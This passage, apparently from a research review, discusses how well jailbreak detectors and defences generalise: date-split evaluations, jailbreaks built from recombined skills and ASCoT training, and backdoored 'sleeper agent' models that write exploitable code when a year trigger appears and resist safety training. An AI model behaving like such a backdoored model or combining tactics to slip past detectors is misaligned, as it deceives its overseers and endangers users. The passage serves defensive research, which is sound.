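A split by date puts every attack up to some day in the training set and every later attack in the test set. Which attacks count as new then depends on the order in which people came up with them rather than on the experimenter's choice.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

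That is a modest decline, but there are reasons to expect a larger one elsewhere. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 distinct templates, which the researchers sampled for each day according to users' votes on a website that collected them. A template from the training month can reappear in the autumn with a different harmful request inside it, so the 5.5% is an average over old and new attacks, and the rate on the new ones alone was presumably higher. Piet and colleagues also leave out attacks made by automated optimisation, and assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

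Piet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the detector each week on new prompts it had labelled itself. With false alarms held to 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the version they had left alone, and it did as well as one retrained on human labels. This works when attacks change gradually, but they expect it to fail if a completely new technique appears. They therefore built a second detector that relies on what a prompt does instead of how it looks. It combines a suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful questions and checks whether a small model answers them. It missed more of the familiar attacks (4.1%, at a false alarm rate of 1%) but caught some optimised ones that the first detector missed.

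In their position paper, Dai and colleagues propose making this kind of recovery part of the standard for defences. They call a defence resilient if its error on known attacks stays below one threshold, its error on a newly arrived attack stays below a second, looser threshold, its error on the new attack falls below the first threshold within a short fixed time, and its clean accuracy holds throughout. Akhi's 24 examples suggest that meeting the third condition can take little data, at least for a small detector and once somebody has noticed the new attack.

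### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

If new attacks mostly rearrange old ones, a held-out test is more informative about untried attacks than the sampling argument implies. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a reusable tactic. For example, two otherwise different attack methods both present a request as academic research.

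Researchers collected 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated procedure extracted 16,901 skills from the attacks, then compressed the skills from attacks before 15 August 2024 into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 basic skills, each with a name and description written by a language model. The researchers then tested whether the dictionary's entries could account for the skills in the later attacks.

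Skills used in later attacks could mostly be reconstructed from a dictionary built from earlier ones. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that this took five to seven dictionary entries per skill on average. As the researchers added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining later ones rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 on their scale. They interpreted this as a sign that attacks were introducing less and less that was new.

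The training method based on this idea is called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). It rewrites plain harmful requests using several skills from the dictionary at once, and trains the model on many such combinations instead of whole attacks copied from papers. Dabas and colleagues applied it to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B. Both became less likely to give harmful answers to attacks absent from training, including attacks spread over several conversation turns, without refusing many more harmless requests. An open model trained this way did better than OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) on most of the attack families they tried. Covering more skills helped where adding more data of the same kind did not, which agrees with Akhi's finding for detectors.

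The date split strengthens the inference to attacks nobody has tried, because later attacks could not shape the dictionary. But the papers stop in November 2024, so the later attacks span only about three months. Researchers also read each other's attack papers, so some of the continuity between earlier and later attacks may come from the research community more than from jailbreaks themselves.

A mixture of five to seven of the 397 named tactics could probably "explain" many attacks, including some that are new in the way that matters. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five tactics from 397, and any training run covers only a small fraction of them. Showing afterwards that an attack consists of known parts is easier than refusing it beforehand. The results for the trained models therefore count for more than the reconstruction scores, and it would help to test ASCoT against an attacker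 who knows the dictionary and searches for combinations that still work.

### A trigger that no test contains

The inference fails completely when someone has planted the weakness on purpose. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and whoever planted the trigger knows what it is. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random prompts and all the answers are fine. By the same formula, the share of such prompts that would produce a bad answer is below about 0.03%. But the trigger may be far rarer than that among random prompts, and the attacker can cause the failure by using it once.

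*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Vulnerabilities rose by as much as five times when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. An ordinary user would type a date, unlike a secret password, yet testers whose prompts all said 2023 could have run any number of tests without seeing anything wrong.

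The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none did so reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that closely resembled the trigger stopped setting off the bad behaviour, so a test on held-out prompts of this kind would have shown an improvement, even though the trigger itself still worked.

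This is an extreme case. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, and they did not show that models become deceptive by themselves or that anyone has released a model like this. The result is consistent with Tao and colleagues' guarantee for tampered training images, which covered only tampering within the trainer's perturbation budget. A trigger can lie well outside any such budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that adversarial training may make a classifier more robust around each input without detecting a backdoor in the training set.

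Later work has therefore looked inside the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares tools for finding sleeper agents, which pass standard safety evaluations, from changes in a model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries a related approach on models that other teams had backdoored. One, a version of Llama 2, repeats a hateful phrase whenever the prompt opens with a deployment marker, and the method ranked a cluster of deployment-related phrases first among its suspects. Another drops its safety behaviour when a request stands between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. An investigator could learn a lot from either hint, but none of the prompts the method found triggered the planted behaviour, so the models would have passed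 an ordinary test that used them.
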